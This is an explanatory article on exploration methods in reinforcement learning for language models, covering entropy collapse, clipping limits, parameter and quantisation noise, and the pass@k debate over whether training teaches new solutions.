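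Sampling several attempts at each problem makes the model more likely to find a rare solution. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a group of 16 contains at least one success about 15 per cent of the time, and a group of 64 about 47 per cent. If every attempt in a group fails, they all receive the same reward, and the group provides no learning signal for GRPO.

### When all attempts look alike

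Training makes successful answers more likely, so the model's choices become less random. This is useful up to a point, but if it happens too quickly, the attempts become nearly identical and the model stops discovering anything. Researchers call this loss of randomness entropy collapse. Suppose one method solves half of the problems and another solves 40 per cent, including some that the first can't. If the model can't tell in advance which method a problem needs, training makes it choose the first more often. Once it stops trying the second, it no longer earns any reward on the problems that only the second can solve. Motwani and colleagues cite work by Cui et al. showing that entropy falls quickly during training and that improvement then levels off.

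The classic remedy is an entropy bonus, but Yang and colleagues note that researchers have achieved strong results both with and without one. The model is usually most uncertain where it plans or changes direction, and more certain where it calculates, so a bonus on every token adds randomness in many places where it doesn't help. Some newer methods target particular tokens, for example by restricting updates on the few that reduce entropy most. Others generate several continuations from points where the model is uncertain. One of these, TreePO, reduces the computation needed to generate answers by up to 43 per cent. Novelty bonuses are also possible, but Yang and colleagues warn that if the bonuses depend on how unusual each token is, a model can earn them by writing incoherent text.

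Another remedy is to raise the limit on how much a token's probability can increase. PPO and GRPO usually stop rewarding increases beyond 20 per cent in one round of updates. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to about 0.012, while the limit never affects a token that already has a probability of 0.9. DAPO raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster, and Baronio and colleagues used this method with a limit of 28 per cent. They also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, so that the new model could explore more freely. Ayoub and colleagues kept a similar penalty because their model was at risk of changing too fast.

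### Noise in the model's weights

Parameter noise, which randomly alters a model's weights, can vary a whole answer instead of single tokens. *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. The altered model writes the answers, and the rewards for those answers train the original model.

Because the altered model generated the answers, Bai and colleagues multiply each token's influence by the ratio of its probability in the original model to its probability in the altered one. A token with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 therefore counts half as much. They cap the ratio so that no single token can dominate. They set the amount of noise by having the original model generate two answers to each problem. If the answers are unusually similar and confident, the noise increases, and otherwise it decreases. This check slows training by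 about 8 per cent. Bai and colleagues report that the method restored much of the variety that GRPO had removed, and that the model solved more problems when it had many attempts.

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns the noise during training. It reports that this can improve performance and speed up learning without more attempts.

Noise can also come from quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The rounding errors slightly change the model's output. *QeRL* (2025) reports that these errors make token choices more random and can therefore help the model explore. Rounding errors stay the same throughout training, so the method adds random noise that shrinks over time.

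The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for two sizes of Qwen2.5. All rows except the last use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. NF4, MXFP4 and NVFP4 are 4-bit formats.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| NF4 | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| MXFP4 | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| NVFP4 | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| NVFP4 with added noise | 83.7% | 90.8% |
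| 16-bit, all weights trained | 84.4% | 91.2% |

*QeRL* claims that 4-bit models consistently beat 16-bit ones, but its figures support this only for NVFP4. If rounding errors helped simply by adding randomness, the other two 4-bit formats should have helped too. The extra noise added 2.3 points for the larger model and 0.4 for the smaller. The practical benefit is clearer, because the model generates answers more than 1.5 times as fast and a 32-billion-parameter model can train on a single graphics processor.

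### New solutions or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model new solutions or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 per cent but a pass@256 of 92 per cent. Training can therefore raise pass@1 on most problems and still lower pass@256, if the model stops trying unusual approaches that sometimes worked.

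Bai and colleagues cite work by Yue et al. and others as evidence that ordinary training improves pass@1 but mostly keeps the model's solutions within what the original model could already produce. Baronio and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same effect. After training to answer in a single turn, their model gained less from further attempts than the original model did, but after training over several turns it gained more.

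Motwani and colleagues agree that the original model's abilities limit what it gains from standard problems, but argue that their chains of problems teach new skills. Their model outperformed the comparison models at up to 128 attempts. Before training, it solved 83 per cent of single problems, so if errors were independent it should have solved about 69 per cent of chains of two. It solved only 35 per cent, which suggests that linking problems requires a separate skill. Fu and colleagues' progress on problems that the model had almost never solved also suggests that training can teach new skills.

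Pass@k can't show that a solution is entirely new. A model that samples its tokens gives every possible answer some probability. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about a 1.3 per cent chance of appearing in 128 attempts. So "new" can only mean too rare to find in a realistic number of attempts.

On this reading, both sides can be right. Training on a fixed set of problems reinforces solutions that the model already finds occasionally. Training in stages can also reinforce solutions that were too rare at first, because each stage makes the next stage's solutions more common. In Motwani and colleagues' experiment, training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four, which the model had not yet trained on, from 6.7 to 15.6 per cent.
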